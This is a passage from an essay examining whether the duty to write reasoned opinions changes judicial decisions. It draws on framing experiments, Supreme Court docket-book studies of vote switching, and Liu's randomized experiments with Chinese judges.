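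Earlier results were mixed too. Takemura, for example, found that giving a justification removed the framing effect in one study but not in another, where the share choosing the gamble still rose from 54 to 81 percent when the wording changed. So the evidence that writing protects people against framing is weaker than Sieck and Yates's results alone would suggest.

The extra thinking people did in fifty minutes, with or without writing, could also explain the result. In *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues (2021) studied quick and slow decisions by 1,846 people in two sessions at least a day apart. They concluded that deliberation makes choices more consistent when the same problem is framed differently, and their participants did not have to write essays. If the extra time is what helps, a judge who thought about a case during an hour's walk might do as well as one who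 spent the hour drafting, though the drafting judge is less likely to let her mind wander.

A second experiment by LeBoeuf and Shafir is closer to a judge's position, because the participants saw both versions of each problem. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking were influenced as easily as the others by the first version they saw, but their answers to the two versions were more consistent. The researchers concluded that extra thought helps people follow a principle when they can see that it applies. A judge also sees two versions of a case. The tenant's brief describes a man one day late after a hospital stay, and the landlord's describes a man who had the notice for nine of the ten days. Reading both briefs carefully may already give a judge much of the benefit that Sieck and Yates's participants, who were not judges, got from writing.

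### Reasons that reach other cases

The judge now returns to her original concern, that it seems unfair to punish a man for a delay he couldn't help. To put this in an opinion, she has to state it as something courts may do. She writes that a court may excuse a short delay caused by illness, which covers many people besides this tenant.

The law professor Frederick Schauer explains why this happens in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), which restates an argument from his 1995 article "Giving Reasons". A reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A donor who says he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa should not be surprised when a friend asks him to give to another charity that does the same. He can still refuse, perhaps because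 he has no money left or the charities differ in some way, but he owes the friend an explanation. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, since other people reasonably rely on both. A court that gives a reason therefore commits itself, at least presumptively, to outcomes in cases it cannot yet foresee.

In the invented state, the highest court did this some years ago when it refused to excuse a tenant who had filed two days late after a car crash. The court's reason was that only the legislature can extend the eviction deadline. That reason also settles the case of the man with the March 1 notice, which the court had never heard of, and the judge has to follow it because she sits on a lower court. If the court had said only that its tenant could have telephoned from the hospital, she could explain that her tenant was different.

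Even without that precedent, she might have hesitated. Her sentence would also cover a tenant with a bad cold and a landlord who missed his own deadline because his bookkeeper was sick. Traynor described this difficulty when he wrote that tentative views may not jell.

Courts sometimes escape the commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce private agreements that kept homes from being sold to buyers of certain races. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when state courts enforce it. Applied consistently, that reasoning would also stop a court from enforcing a will with a racial condition, or from removing a trespasser whom an owner had excluded because of race. According to Schauer, the Court was unwilling to go that far and avoided mentioning *Shelley* in later cases where the reasoning might have applied.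 A top court can do this more easily than the judge in the example. Still, Schauer thinks a court's words keep some force, because a lawyer who argues against them has to explain them away, while the opponent can just quote them.

A judge can also avoid committing herself by giving a narrower reason. If no precedent stood in her way, she could excuse the delay "in the unusual circumstances of this case". The tenant would still win, and the judge would have committed herself to almost nothing in the next tenant's case. Schauer regards narrow reasons as a sensible choice for a court that wants to keep its freedom. But if a judge can give a narrow reason, the need to generalise is more likely to change the wording of the opinion than the outcome of the case.

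The facts of the case may also distort the judge's view of the rule. In a discussion of Schauer's work, the law professor Emily Sherwin observes that the case in hand tends to look more typical than it is, and that judges want to do justice to the people in front of them. They may therefore state reasons that suit that case but work badly in later ones. A judge thinking about a man in a hospital bed may not think of the tenants who will claim illness to gain a few weeks, even though the rule she states commits her to their cases.

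### Readers who will look for mistakes

The judge could still bluff by writing that the agent had "evidently" agreed to wait, or by mentioning the car crash case in a footnote and calling it different. But the landlord's lawyer knows the transcript, the colleague who voted the other way can quote the definition of "receipt" in a dissent, and the state's highest court can reverse her.

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on it in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that it makes people think harder only under particular conditions. People are most likely to examine their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, care about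 accuracy and how people reach their decisions, and have a legitimate reason for asking. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view. Those who commit to a position before learning that they must explain it tend to look for arguments to defend it.

An earlier Tetlock experiment, from 1983, helps explain why timing matters. People read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not have to justify their answers gave too much weight to whatever they read first, as did those who were told only after reading the evidence that they would have to. People who knew before they started reading did not make this mistake. Expecting to justify their answers seems to have affected how people took in the evidence, but only if they expected it before they read.

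Judges meet only some of these conditions. They know before they open the briefs that they may have to publish reasons, which probably makes them read more carefully. If so, much of the benefit comes before the tentative vote, because careful reading leads to better first votes and leaves fewer mistakes for drafting to catch. This benefit would never show up as a vote switch, however large it was. By the same reasoning, a judge who knows that a case will end in an unexplained order loses it from the start.

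When a judge begins to draft, she has already voted in front of her colleagues and knows how they voted. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, she is now likely to defend her vote or to conform. Readers outside the room, such as the highest court's judges, are a better audience because they are well informed, she may not know what they think, and they have the authority to demand a proper answer. Drafting with them in mind makes her less likely to bluff, though she may still be attached to her first vote.

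In the invented case, she tells her colleagues that she cannot find a ground for excusing the delay, changes her vote, and writes a short opinion for the landlord. This is an author switch, and it changes the outcome. Some readers will think her first vote was more just, since a man has now lost the chance to defend his home because of a one-day delay. Having to write out her reasons led her to follow the law made by the legislature and the highest court, though it was harsh in this case.

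### If the test were "good cause"

Now suppose the legislature amends the statute to let a court accept a late answer "for good cause", without defining the phrase. The car crash case no longer prevents a court from accepting one, because the legislature has given courts the power they lacked. The phone call and the meaning of "receipt" no longer matter much.

The opinion for the tenant is easy to write. He was in the hospital when the notice came, he made an honest mistake in counting the days and was one day late, and the delay did no harm. The opinion for the landlord is nearly as easy. The man was home for nine of the ten days, he could have asked someone when the period began, and the legislature set a short deadline because it wanted these disputes settled quickly. Both opinions use the record accurately, and neither contradicts a precedent. Whichever side the judge first favoured,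 she can write an opinion for it that no reviewing court would call unreasonable.

Rereading such a draft is unlikely to reveal a gap, because nothing in it depends on a missing fact. The judge can keep her reasons narrow, and her colleagues can disagree with how she weighed the facts but cannot show that she made a mistake. Writing out reasons is therefore a weaker check when the law is less definite. It stopped the first opinion because the statute, the precedent and the record each ruled out a sentence that the judge needed.

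Schauer points out that judges who say an opinion "won't write", including those who would never call themselves realists, are admitting that they sensed the right outcome before they searched for legal support. That search failed under the strict deadline, but it will almost always succeed under a "good cause" standard.

Writing the opinion could still help if the judge seriously tries to write the landlord's version as well as the tenant's. A vague standard leaves a lot of room for framing, so the case may look different to her once she does. But having to justify a result doesn't force her to write both versions, since she can justify it with the tenant's alone.

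A standard can also become more definite over time. If the court publishes its reasons whenever it applies "good cause", then after thirty cases there may be one about an overnight hospital stay, and the judge will have to follow it or explain why not. If the court decides most of these appeals in unpublished rulings that don't count as precedent, these limits don't build up, and the standard stays almost as open as it was at the start.

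### Whether speaking would do as well

If the judge had only had to explain herself aloud, she might have kept her first vote. In *Embracing the Writing-Centered Legal Process* (2004), the law professor Suzanne Ehrenberg compares two legal systems that differ in roughly this way. English appeal judges traditionally gave most of their judgments aloud, as soon as the lawyers had finished arguing. The lawyers also argued mainly by speaking, and the courts required nothing in writing beforehand until around 1990, and then only a summary. American appeal judges rely mainly on long written briefs and may spend weeks or months on an opinion.

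Ehrenberg thinks the English idea of holding judges accountable is that people should be able to watch them decide, while the American idea is that people should be able to read a full explanation. She prefers the American way, and argues that writing leads to better reasoned and more just decisions because it helps people generate ideas and notice ambiguities and inconsistencies. She quotes the Scottish judge Lord Cockburn, who remarked that people don't mind "speaking nonsense which they would hesitate to put permanently down upon paper".

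The tenant's case suggests that she is partly right. The mistake about the phone call is the most likely to survive a spoken judgment, because a judge can say "as we have heard, the agent agreed" without giving a page number. Reading "receipt" in its everyday sense might survive too, unless one of the lawyers had read out the definition. But a spoken reason is as general as a written one, and a precedent rules it out just as firmly. A spoken judgment also has a critical audience, because the landlord's lawyer is in the courtroom listening for errors.

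Speaking can improve reasoning as well. Oldfather describes experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. People who talked through their moves did better than people who worked in silence. Much legal reasoning also proceeds in logical steps, and some of the benefit that judges attribute to writing may come from putting thoughts into words, whether spoken or written.

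Conversation also has an advantage over writing, because a lawyer can raise an objection that a judge drafting alone would have to think of herself. Mark Kravitz (2009), in *Written and Oral Persuasion in the United States Courts*, recalls Socrates' complaint in Plato that written words only repeat themselves when you ask what they mean. Kravitz, a federal trial judge, found oral argument so valuable that he heard it on nearly every substantial motion. Bereiter and Scardamalia described knowledge transforming as a way for people to do alone what they normally do only with others. On that view, a judge who has already argued a case through with sharp colleagues should gain less from drafting than one who has not.

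Americans adopted written opinions mainly for reasons other than improving judges' thinking. A Connecticut law of 1784, the first of its kind in the country, required judges to put their reasons in writing. Kravitz notes that one declared purpose was to lay a foundation for the state's own common law. Much earlier, the English judge Sir Edward Coke had warned that having to write opinions would take judges away from their other work and fill the shelves with "Elephantini libri", or elephantine books.

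The difference between the two systems is also smaller than it used to be. Kravitz reports that English judges still deliver judgments aloud but now more often take time to consider first. Those who do have probably made notes and may have written out most of the judgment. The contrast is sharpest between a judge who speaks at once and one who drafts for a month, but the second also has far more time to think. Time may also be what reduced the framing effects in the experiments. Researchers could separate the effect of writing from the effect of time only if judges decided the same cases orally and in writing and took equally long over each.

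## How often votes change during drafting, and why

Justices' private records show how many votes changed between the conference and the published decision, but they cannot separate the effect of writing from the effect of time. The best of these records are docket books, in which a justice noted how each colleague had voted. Urofsky (2015), in his *Introduction* to an issue of the *Journal of Supreme Court History*, compares these notebooks, which had small locks, to a teenage girl's diary. Some entries list only who voted to affirm and who to reverse, while others are close to transcripts. Researchers count the differences between the conference votes in a docket book and the published votes.

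Justices James McReynolds and Louis Brandeis burned their docket books at the end of each term. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone kept his, but his handwriting is so bad that scholars often cannot read his notes of the discussion. A justice usually recorded everyone's votes, though, so one surviving book can cover a whole term. In 2014 the Court relaxed its tight restrictions on a set from the 1920s and 1930s held by its curator.

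### How many votes change, and in which direction

The debate began with Howard's *On the Fluidity of Judicial Choice* (1968), which used the papers of Justice Frank Murphy, who served in the 1940s, to describe votes and opinions that changed before decisions were published. Howard thought such changes were so common that a published vote was a poor guide to what a justice believed.

Howard's evidence consisted largely of individual cases, so the political scientist Saul Brenner used the records to measure how often votes changed and how many of the changes were towards the majority. Brenner's studies of 1980 and 1982 covered the Vinson and Warren Courts (1946 to 1969), each named after its chief justice. *The Attitudinal Model and Fluidity Voting on the United States Supreme Court* (Brenner and Dorff, 1992) then questioned Howard's argument directly.

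Hagle and Spaeth (1991), in *Voting Fluidity and the Attitudinal Model of Supreme Court Decision Making*, used three justices' docket books to study the Warren Court's argued cases. The conference majority kept enough votes to win in 1,793 of them. In another 89, it lost enough votes that the other side won.

A 2015 article by Barry Cushman, a law professor at Notre Dame, gives a more detailed breakdown. It covers 59 major cases from the 1929 to 1933 terms, most of them under Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. He reports 40 changes. In 28 of them, a justice who had dissented at conference or passed (declined to vote) ended up with the majority. In nine, a justice who had voted with the majority or passed ended up in dissent. In the other three, a justice's change of side created a new majority.

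Nine justices voting in 59 cases cast at most 531 votes, so the 40 changes amount to about 7.5 percent of the votes. But at least 13 of the changes began as passes, so they were not switches from one side to the other. That leaves 26 clear switches, or about 5 percent of the votes, and one change that Cushman could not classify. Because each case has up to nine votes, a small share of changed votes can affect a larger share of cases. Of the 34 cases the justices decided unanimously, 13 had not been unanimous at conference.

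Seven out of ten changes went towards the side that was already winning. In *Inside the Taft Court*, Cushman found the same tendency in 117 major cases from the 1920s. In *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (2016), he studied 62 major decisions from 1934 to 1936 and again found conference losers joining the winners. Brenner, Caporale and Winter's *Fluidity and Coalition Sizes on the Supreme Court* (1996) looked at every kind of switch and similarly found that members of a conference majority tended to stay where they were. Switching tended to enlarge the majority or make the decision unanimous.

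Most of these changes therefore offer little support for the judges' claim about writing. A justice in the majority writes the opinion for the Court, so a justice who loses at conference and later signs that opinion has not switched after trying and failing to write one for the Court.

The justices who moved to the majority most often in the early 1930s were those further from the Court's ideological centre. McReynolds, a conservative, accounted for 10 of the 28 moves, and Brandeis, a liberal, for five. Hughes and Owen Roberts, who sat at the centre, accounted for none. Brenner's explanation for a similar pattern on the Vinson Court was that justices with extreme views lose more conference votes and so have more chances to move towards the middle.

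### Going along with the majority

Many of the justices on the losing side seem to have switched because they thought it improper to keep dissenting. The American Bar Association's canons of judicial ethics, drafted by a committee under William Howard Taft, Hughes's predecessor, urged judges not to "yield to pride of opinion" and discouraged dissents except on fundamental questions. Justice Pierce Butler regarded dissents as a form of vanity and acquiesced "for the sake of harmony & the Court." Hughes once returned a draft to Stone with the comment "I choke a little at swallowing your analysis," but added that he saw no useful purpose in exposing his own views.

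Later justices also sometimes joined a majority they had disagreed with. Foote and Lacy (2015) cite Justice Stanley Reed, who agreed to make *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the school segregation case, unanimous after telling his colleagues "I'm not going to stand out." In 1968 Justice Hugo Black switched his vote in a case about union voting rules to avoid dissenting alone. Justices call this a "graveyard dissent." Maltzman, Spriggs and Wahlbeck (2000), in *Crafting Law on the Supreme Court*, quote a 1989 note in which Justice Byron White used the term, telling a colleague that he had been "the other way" but would acquiesce.

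Justices were much more likely to join the majority out of courtesy before the Second World War. They were unanimous in 89 percent of their decisions in the 1930 term and 64 percent in the 1938 term, after President Franklin Roosevelt had begun to fill vacancies. Since Chief Justice Hughes retired in 1941, the figure has rarely passed 50 percent. In *The Hughes Court Docket Books*, a study of the terms from 1937 to 1940, Cushman concludes that the newer justices rejected the older custom of giving way. Counts from the 1920s and 1930s may therefore exaggerate how often justices do this today.

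The effort of writing also affected votes. Nearly all the justices of the early 1930s had a single clerk and most wrote their own opinions, so a dissent took a good deal of work. A justice who joins the majority to avoid that work has changed a vote because of writing, even though no argument has failed. The need to write may therefore discourage a justice from setting down a good objection, which complicates the view that it acts as a check on judges.

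A justice who joins the majority may have changed its opinion first. Urofsky, who has written a book on dissent at the Court, says that justices most often withhold a finished dissent because the majority's author has accepted enough of it. Black used to say that nothing kept "the boys on their toes" like the threat of a dissent. In a docket book, such a vote change looks the same as one by a justice who simply gave in.

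### Strategy, the chief justice and doubt

Other explanations for switching votes concern what the opinion will say. In *Marshaling the Court*, the political scientist Walter Murphy pointed out that a justice who wants to make law has to persuade at least four colleagues twice, once to vote the same way and once to join an opinion that sets out the principles. Each colleague can therefore bargain, offering to join if a paragraph is cut or threatening to leave if it stays. A justice can also join a side he or she dislikes in order to influence the wording.

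The chief justice has an extra reason to vote insincerely, because he assigns the opinion only when he is in the majority. Critics accused Warren Burger, chief justice from 1969 to 1986, of voting with majorities he disagreed with so that he could assign the opinion, and of sometimes dissenting later. If they were right, some of his recorded vote switches involved no change of mind.

In *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court* (1996), Maltzman and Wahlbeck tested these explanations against each other for the years 1969 to 1985. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of a vote switch, holding the other factors constant. They found that strategic policy considerations were the main cause. Uncertainty about the issues mattered only in limited instances, such as complex cases. Institutional pressures, including the chief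 justice's interest in protecting his prerogatives, also had only a limited effect.

This is good evidence that justices do not switch at random, but weaker evidence that arguments do not persuade them. Suppose a moderate justice leaves a majority after a very conservative colleague circulates a draft. She may be trying to stop a rule she dislikes, or she may have read the draft and decided that it misreads the statute. Even in the second case, she would probably find more to object to in that colleague's draft than in a fellow moderate's, so a regression on the justices' views and votes would give the same result either way.

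In *Bargaining Power in the Supreme Court*, Lax and Rader (2015) found that the choice of author had striking effects on vote switching, and inferred that authors have a disproportionate influence on what the opinion says. If colleagues' votes depend on who is writing, the text must matter to them, though this could be because of the rule it lays down or the quality of its reasons.

Doubt at conference is easier to see in individual cases. In a 1949 case that Howard describes, the justices voted 5–4 to reverse, but the Court ended up affirming with only one dissent. A clerk had put question marks beside three of the five votes to reverse, including Justice Murphy's. Those three justices apparently had misgivings from the start, so it would be misleading to say that drafting overturned firm convictions.

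Justices sometimes switch votes so that the Court can reach a judgment, rather than out of doubt or persuasion. Davidson's *The Mechanics of Judicial Vote Switching* collects cases in which the justices split three ways between upholding a ruling, overturning it and sending it back, with no majority for any option. In *Green Tree v. Bazzle* (2003), Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that he would have preferred to uphold the lower court, but he voted to send the case back because otherwise there would be "no controlling judgment of the Court."

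Most strategic votes come with no such explanation. In *Bargaining and Strategic Voting on Appellate Courts*, Parameswaran, Cameron and Kornhauser present a mathematical model in which some judges vote for an outcome they do not favour, particularly when the facts of a case are extreme. The resulting majorities make the court look less divided than it is. The model does not measure how often this happens, but it gives a reason to expect that judges sometimes vote together without having been persuaded.

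### A ceiling on opinions that would not write

The published counts at least put an upper limit on how often an opinion for the Court "won't write." Judges use the phrase when an author abandons the side he or she had to defend because he or she can't find the reasons to support it. The author must therefore switch sides, after which either the outcome flips, as in *Lee*, or the majority survives and another justice writes for it, as reportedly happened when Barrett changed her mind in *PennEast*.

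In Hagle and Spaeth's figures for the Warren Court's argued cases, the side that had lost at conference went on to win 89 cases and lose 1,793, so it won 4.7 percent of the time. If in all 89 the opinion's author was among the justices who left the majority, and left because the draft had failed, then opinions that would not write changed the outcome in between five and six cases a term.

That is far too generous, because a 5–4 majority breaks up if any one member leaves, and the author is only one of the five. If each member was equally likely to leave, the author was the one who left in about 18 of the 89 cases, or 1 percent of the total. A 6–3 majority has to lose two of its six members, so the author's chance of being one of them rises to a third, which would make about 30 cases, or 1.6 percent. Some of these authors would have changed their minds anyway after talking to a colleague.

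The assumption that an opinion's author is as likely to switch votes as the other justices in the majority is a guess, and it could be wrong in either direction. An author spends weeks with the argument and may find its faults before anyone else, which would make a switch more likely. But an author can also word the opinion to avoid a personal doubt, and the chief justice may have assigned it to someone likely to hold the majority together.

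The 89 cases leave out authors who gave up the assignment without changing who won. Cushman's count gives a rough upper limit that includes them. Of the nine moves into dissent he counted, five were by justices who had passed at conference, and by custom the opinion goes to someone who voted with the majority. The other four occurred in three cases, because Stone and Roberts both left the majority in one of them. So at most three cases could have had an author who gave up the assignment and dissented.

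Hughes also changed sides in two cases to form new 5–4 majorities, and he could conceivably have been drafting for the other side in both. Counting both gives five cases out of 59, or 8.5 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because Hughes did not write the Court's opinion in either case, and an author who switches and creates a new majority may well keep the opinion, as Kennedy did. The third new majority does not count because the conference had tied 4–4, so there was no majority to write for.

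Both ceilings depend on accurate docket books and sincere conference votes. A chief justice who voted with the majority only to control the assignment, gave himself the opinion and then dissented would look the same in the records as an author whose draft had failed. The Warren Court figure also holds only if Hagle and Spaeth's two groups include every argued case apart from ties. Neither ceiling counts an author who got stuck but finished the opinion without changing the vote, or one whose first vote was right because the author, knowing that an opinion was due, had read the briefs carefully. Both ceilings come from one court, and Cushman chose cases that scholars regard as major, in which justices may well struggle more than in routine appeals.

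### When a reader changes sides

Drafts can also change the minds of the justices who read them. If drafts caused all 26 of the clear switches Cushman identified, writing would have changed about 5 percent of the votes, but some of those justices surely went along without being persuaded.

Cohen (2021) notes in *A Tale of Two Vote Switches* that the public usually learns of such changes long afterwards, if at all. Recent leaks have shortened the wait. Above the Law's *Samuel Alito Was the Big Supreme Court Loser This Term* (2024) relays a report by Joan Biskupic of CNN that Justice Samuel Alito lost the majority in two cases that term because his drafts went too far for his colleagues. Alito evidently had no trouble writing the opinions, but they failed to persuade enough of his colleagues, who may have found the reasoning poor or simply wanted a narrower rule.

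In the same term, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson changed her vote in *Fischer v. United States*, a case about charges against people who stormed the Capitol, well after the conference. Vladeck relays this *New York Times* report in *Optics Over Politics* and infers that the first vote was 5–4. The published vote was 6–3, with Jackson in the majority. Like other justices who lost at conference, she joined the winners, but she probably did not do so just to avoid a fuss, because the custom of giving way had long since faded and she published a separate opinion explaining her position.

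A 1944 memo gives a rare view of a justice deciding whether to dissent. In *Prince v. Massachusetts*, the state had applied its child labour law to a Jehovah's Witness who took a girl in her care onto the street at night to offer religious literature. Justice Wiley Rutledge circulated a draft upholding the law. Justice Frank Murphy told his clerk that Rutledge had made "something of an impressive case" and that it was not difficult to come out on the same side. But all his instincts were against it, and he wanted to dissent "if I can stand on firm ground." He suspected the prosecutors' motives and was confident that he was right, even though he answered "Very little" when he asked himself what in the record supported the suspicion.

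Murphy dissented alone, and Howard remarks on how absolute the published dissent is compared with the memo. Reading Rutledge's reasons had made Murphy doubt his position, but having to write out his own did not make him give it up. If he had signed Rutledge's opinion, a researcher who had only the votes could not have told whether the draft had convinced him or he no longer wanted to dissent alone.

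Cushman says he cannot tell from the docket books which justices came to think the majority was right and which went along for collegiality or appearances, and he does not try. Justices can also misread a colleague's vote. In 1922 Brandeis joined the decision that struck down a federal tax on child labour. Three decades later Justice Felix Frankfurter, who had been close to Brandeis, relied in a dissent on the assumption that Brandeis had thought the tax unconstitutional. But according to the legal scholar Alexander Bickel, who studied Brandeis's unpublished opinions, Brandeis had acquiesced largely for tactical reasons.

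### The same result for different reasons

Vote counts miss cases in which a judge's reasons change but his vote does not. In *Colegrove v. Green* (1946), voters asked the federal courts to intervene because Illinois had drawn congressional districts of very unequal size. Rutledge at first shared the general doubts about whether courts should decide such a political question. He later concluded that they could, but still cast the deciding vote against intervening because he saw no workable remedy. Howard could trace the change only through conference notes. It mattered a good deal for later cases, because a court with no power to hear a complaint must always dismiss it, while a court that only lacks a good remedy may later find one.

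Sometimes the reasons in an opinion change because a colleague insists. In *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940), a case about religious solicitation, Stone withheld a separate opinion after Roberts deleted a passage from the majority opinion. Maltzman and colleagues use private papers to reconstruct the process in more detail for *Pennsylvania v. Muniz* (1990). The police had videotaped a drunk driving suspect answering questions about his name, address and age without first giving him the warning, required by *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), that he had a right to remain silent. Justice William Brennan, usually a firm defender of *Miranda*, wrote for the Court.

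Brennan's first draft recognised an exception for routine booking questions but doubted that it applied in this case. He wanted to send the case back so that the state could show an administrative need for the questions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected to that test and threatened to withhold her support. Brennan promptly circulated a new draft that accepted the exception and dropped the doubts.

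He had already explained himself in a letter to Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented. He wrote that everyone except the two of them would recognise an exception, so he had made "the strategic judgment" to concede it and use his control of the opinion to define it narrowly. Nothing suggests that he had trouble writing the first version or came to think it wrong, but one colleague would not sign it. The passage on booking questions still did not win a majority, because four other justices thought no exception was needed.

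To avoid relying on anecdotes like this one, Maltzman and colleagues used Brennan's records of circulating drafts to study how many drafts authors sent round and how colleagues responded. They conclude that authors' and colleagues' choices reflect the need to get five justices behind one opinion. But a count of drafts cannot show how often the legal reason changed. Justice Lewis Powell told his new clerks that a later draft might contain stylistic revisions, corrected citations or concessions to win a colleague's support, and a draft with any of these changes adds one to the count.

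## Experiments that make judges give reasons

Court decisions rarely allow a fair comparison between cases decided with and without written reasons, because judges choose which cases get opinions. An experimenter can make a fair comparison by giving every judge the same file and randomly requiring some of them to give reasons. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar in age, temperament and politics, so a clear difference in their decisions probably comes from the requirement to give reasons.

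Experiments have shown that judges can miss what influences them. Wistrich and Rachlinski (2017), in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, describe one in which administrative law judges set damages for a secretary whose employer had fired her for complaining about ethnic ridicule. Half of them read that she had seen a similar case on a television court show. The others also read that the plaintiff on the show had won $415,300. The median award was $6,250 without that figure and $50,000 with it. When researchers asked appeal judges about the testimony, all of them called it inadmissible, but 87 percent said that admitting it would have been a harmless error. If judges can overlook an influence that large, they may also overestimate or underestimate how much writing affects their decisions.

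### The corrupt official

The legal scholar John Zhuang Liu (2018) applied this method to opinion writing in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* Chinese judges who had to write reasons before deciding were significantly less swayed by dislike of a defendant than judges who decided straight away. Liu (2016) described an earlier version of the experiment in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, as part of a doctoral dissertation. In that version, 145 serving judges from Zhejiang province took part on laptops and tablets during training classes, though the final figures may differ.

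In the case, three men rob a woman in her car and flee on a motorcycle. She drives after them to get her wallet back and hits the motorcycle, and one of the men later dies. The judge has to decide whether to acquit her because she acted in lawful self-defence or convict her of manslaughter because she went too far. Liu gave a random half of the judges one more fact: the woman was a government official, and the 80,360 yuan she lost came from a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it had no bearing on self-defence. Liu also randomly assigned some judges to write formal reasons before giving a decision, while the others could decide at once, with no time limit.

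Judges who decided at once gave the ordinary woman an average of 0.74 years and the corrupt official 2.04. Those who wrote first gave 0.62 and 0.96 years. Knowing about the bribe therefore added about sixteen months to the sentence when judges decided at once and about four months when they wrote first.

That is a large difference, but each group had only about two dozen judges. The important comparison is between the sixteen months and the four, and in the dissertation it did not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. If writing made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large somewhat less than one time in ten, and researchers usually require less than one in twenty.

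The verdicts are weaker evidence. Among judges who decided at once, 71 percent convicted the official and 56 percent convicted the ordinary woman. Among those who wrote first, 57 percent convicted the official and 60 percent the woman. The gap closed, as Liu had predicted, but even the original gap could have been due to chance. Judges who say that an opinion "won't write" are usually talking about who wins, and the experiment provides better evidence about sentence length.

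Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that writing does little where the law is vague. Whether self-defence went too far is a matter of degree, and a competent judge could probably write a respectable opinion either way. The writers treated the two women more alike, and this didn't require any draft to fail. Perhaps, because a judge can't cite the bribe as a reason, writing kept attention on the facts that could be cited.

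Writing may not have been necessary. Liu made other judges wait one minute before they could decide, and they gave the official 0.98 years and the other woman 0.65, almost the same as the judges who wrote reasons. The published article also reports that forced deliberation had a similar effect. A judge who spends weeks on an appeal has already deliberated for much longer than a minute before drafting begins. If writing only made judges pause, the result matters most for judges who rule quickly, such as those setting bail or ruling on objections during a trial, and it is a poor guide to what drafting adds at the Supreme Court.

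Liu also checked whether writing reasons simply makes judges ignore distinctions. In a second case, the extra fact was that the defendant had offended before, which judges are supposed to consider under Chinese law. Neither writing nor waiting reduced its effect on the sentences. With so few judges in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction, but this is the pattern that a defender of reason-giving would hope for. In the published article, Liu found that having judges delegate the reason-writing reinforced the bias.

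At the end of the dissertation experiment, the judges reported how often their feelings towards litigants influenced their decisions in practice. One in eight said never, and three in five said only in extreme circumstances. The sentences they gave the corrupt official suggest that some of them were mistaken.

### Before the verdict or after it

The corrupt official experiment compared writing with deciding straight away. In another experiment in the dissertation, every judge wrote reasons and only the order differed. Reasons-first judges had to finish their reasons before they could reach the decision page, while decision-first judges entered their decision and explained it on the next page. Most were civil judges from local courts, 32 years old on average, who were attending a course on academic writing. Liu warns that they may have been more ambitious than their colleagues.

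In this case a man was rushing his wife to the hospital on his motorcycle, because her waters had broken, when he hit a lawyer. The lawyer spent 56 days in hospital and claimed 229,369 yuan in lost income, about three years' pay for the motorcyclist. According to Liu, the law required full payment, but the motorcyclist asked the court to reduce the sum. Of the 44 judges who decided before writing their reasons, 14 (32 percent) awarded the full amount, compared with 24 of the 37 (65 percent) who wrote their reasons first. The average awards were 138,402 yuan and 183,490 yuan respectively.

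This is the clearest result in the dissertation. Chance is an unlikely explanation, although with groups this small the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percentage points. The design also separates reasons given after a decision from reasons that may have influenced it. Both groups produced a decision and a justification, but the decision-first judges entered their decisions before writing, so their reasons could have affected the outcome only if they had worked them out beforehand.

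The reasons-first judges also reported less confidence, averaging 56 percent, compared with 69 percent for the decision-first judges. Liu thinks the decision-first judges convinced themselves of the result while defending it, which fits what Lerner and Tetlock found about people who commit to a position before they have to explain it. In Sieck and Yates's framing experiments, however, the people who wrote ended up more confident.

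A decision-first design is useful for comparing what influenced a judge with what the judge wrote. Liu describes an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn in which judges reached a verdict and then wrote their reasons, with no chance to revise. They convicted more often when the defendant showed no sympathy for his victim, but their reasons did not mention his attitude. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, likewise found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased result. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, found that a precedent influenced 48 Chinese judges although they did not cite it. That omission is less revealing, however, because China forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment.

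A decision-first experiment cannot show whether writing would have changed the verdict, because judges write only after deciding. A reasons-first experiment can show that, but researchers control only the order in which judges fill in the pages. A judge who made up his mind while reading about the motorcycle may have written reasons for a decision he had already made. This can't have been true of everyone, since the two groups' results differed so much.

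Appeal judges follow neither order, because they cast a tentative vote before writing but can still change it. Researchers could copy this process by asking every participant for a tentative vote, having half of them draft an opinion for that side while the rest spend the same time rereading the file, and then letting everyone vote again. The difference in vote switches between the two groups would approximate how often an opinion "won't write." Liu's reasons-first judges had not told anyone which side they favoured, but an appeal judge leaving a conference has, and that commitment probably makes the judge harder to move. The 33-point difference may therefore exaggerate the effect of drafting on an appeal court. It is a better guide to the effect on a trial judge who writes before announcing anything.

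Something other than working through the reasons may have moved the reasons-first judges. In a further experiment, the dissertation's judges decided whether a man could leave his estate to his mistress rather than to the wife who had nursed him. Before deciding, half had to explain a difficult doctrine of German property law that had nothing to do with the case. Of those 40 judges, 27 upheld the will, compared with 17 of the 37 who didn't have to explain the doctrine. Liu concludes that a formal legal task puts judges in a more deliberate frame of mind. If so, part of the effect of writing reasons may come from being made to think like a lawyer, whatever the reasons turn out to be. But the difference was only marginally significant, and many published priming effects, as psychologists call effects of this sort, have disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments.

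Liu also tested whether an audience would affect judges' decisions. He gave another 57 judges a case about a man who had drowned while saving a boy, and an insurance contract that excluded deaths from dangers people bring on themselves. He told some of them that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously. These judges decided much as the others did. Liu suspects that the audience was too weak a threat, which is reasonable, since the students had no power over the judges and would not know their names.

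### Reasons for and against

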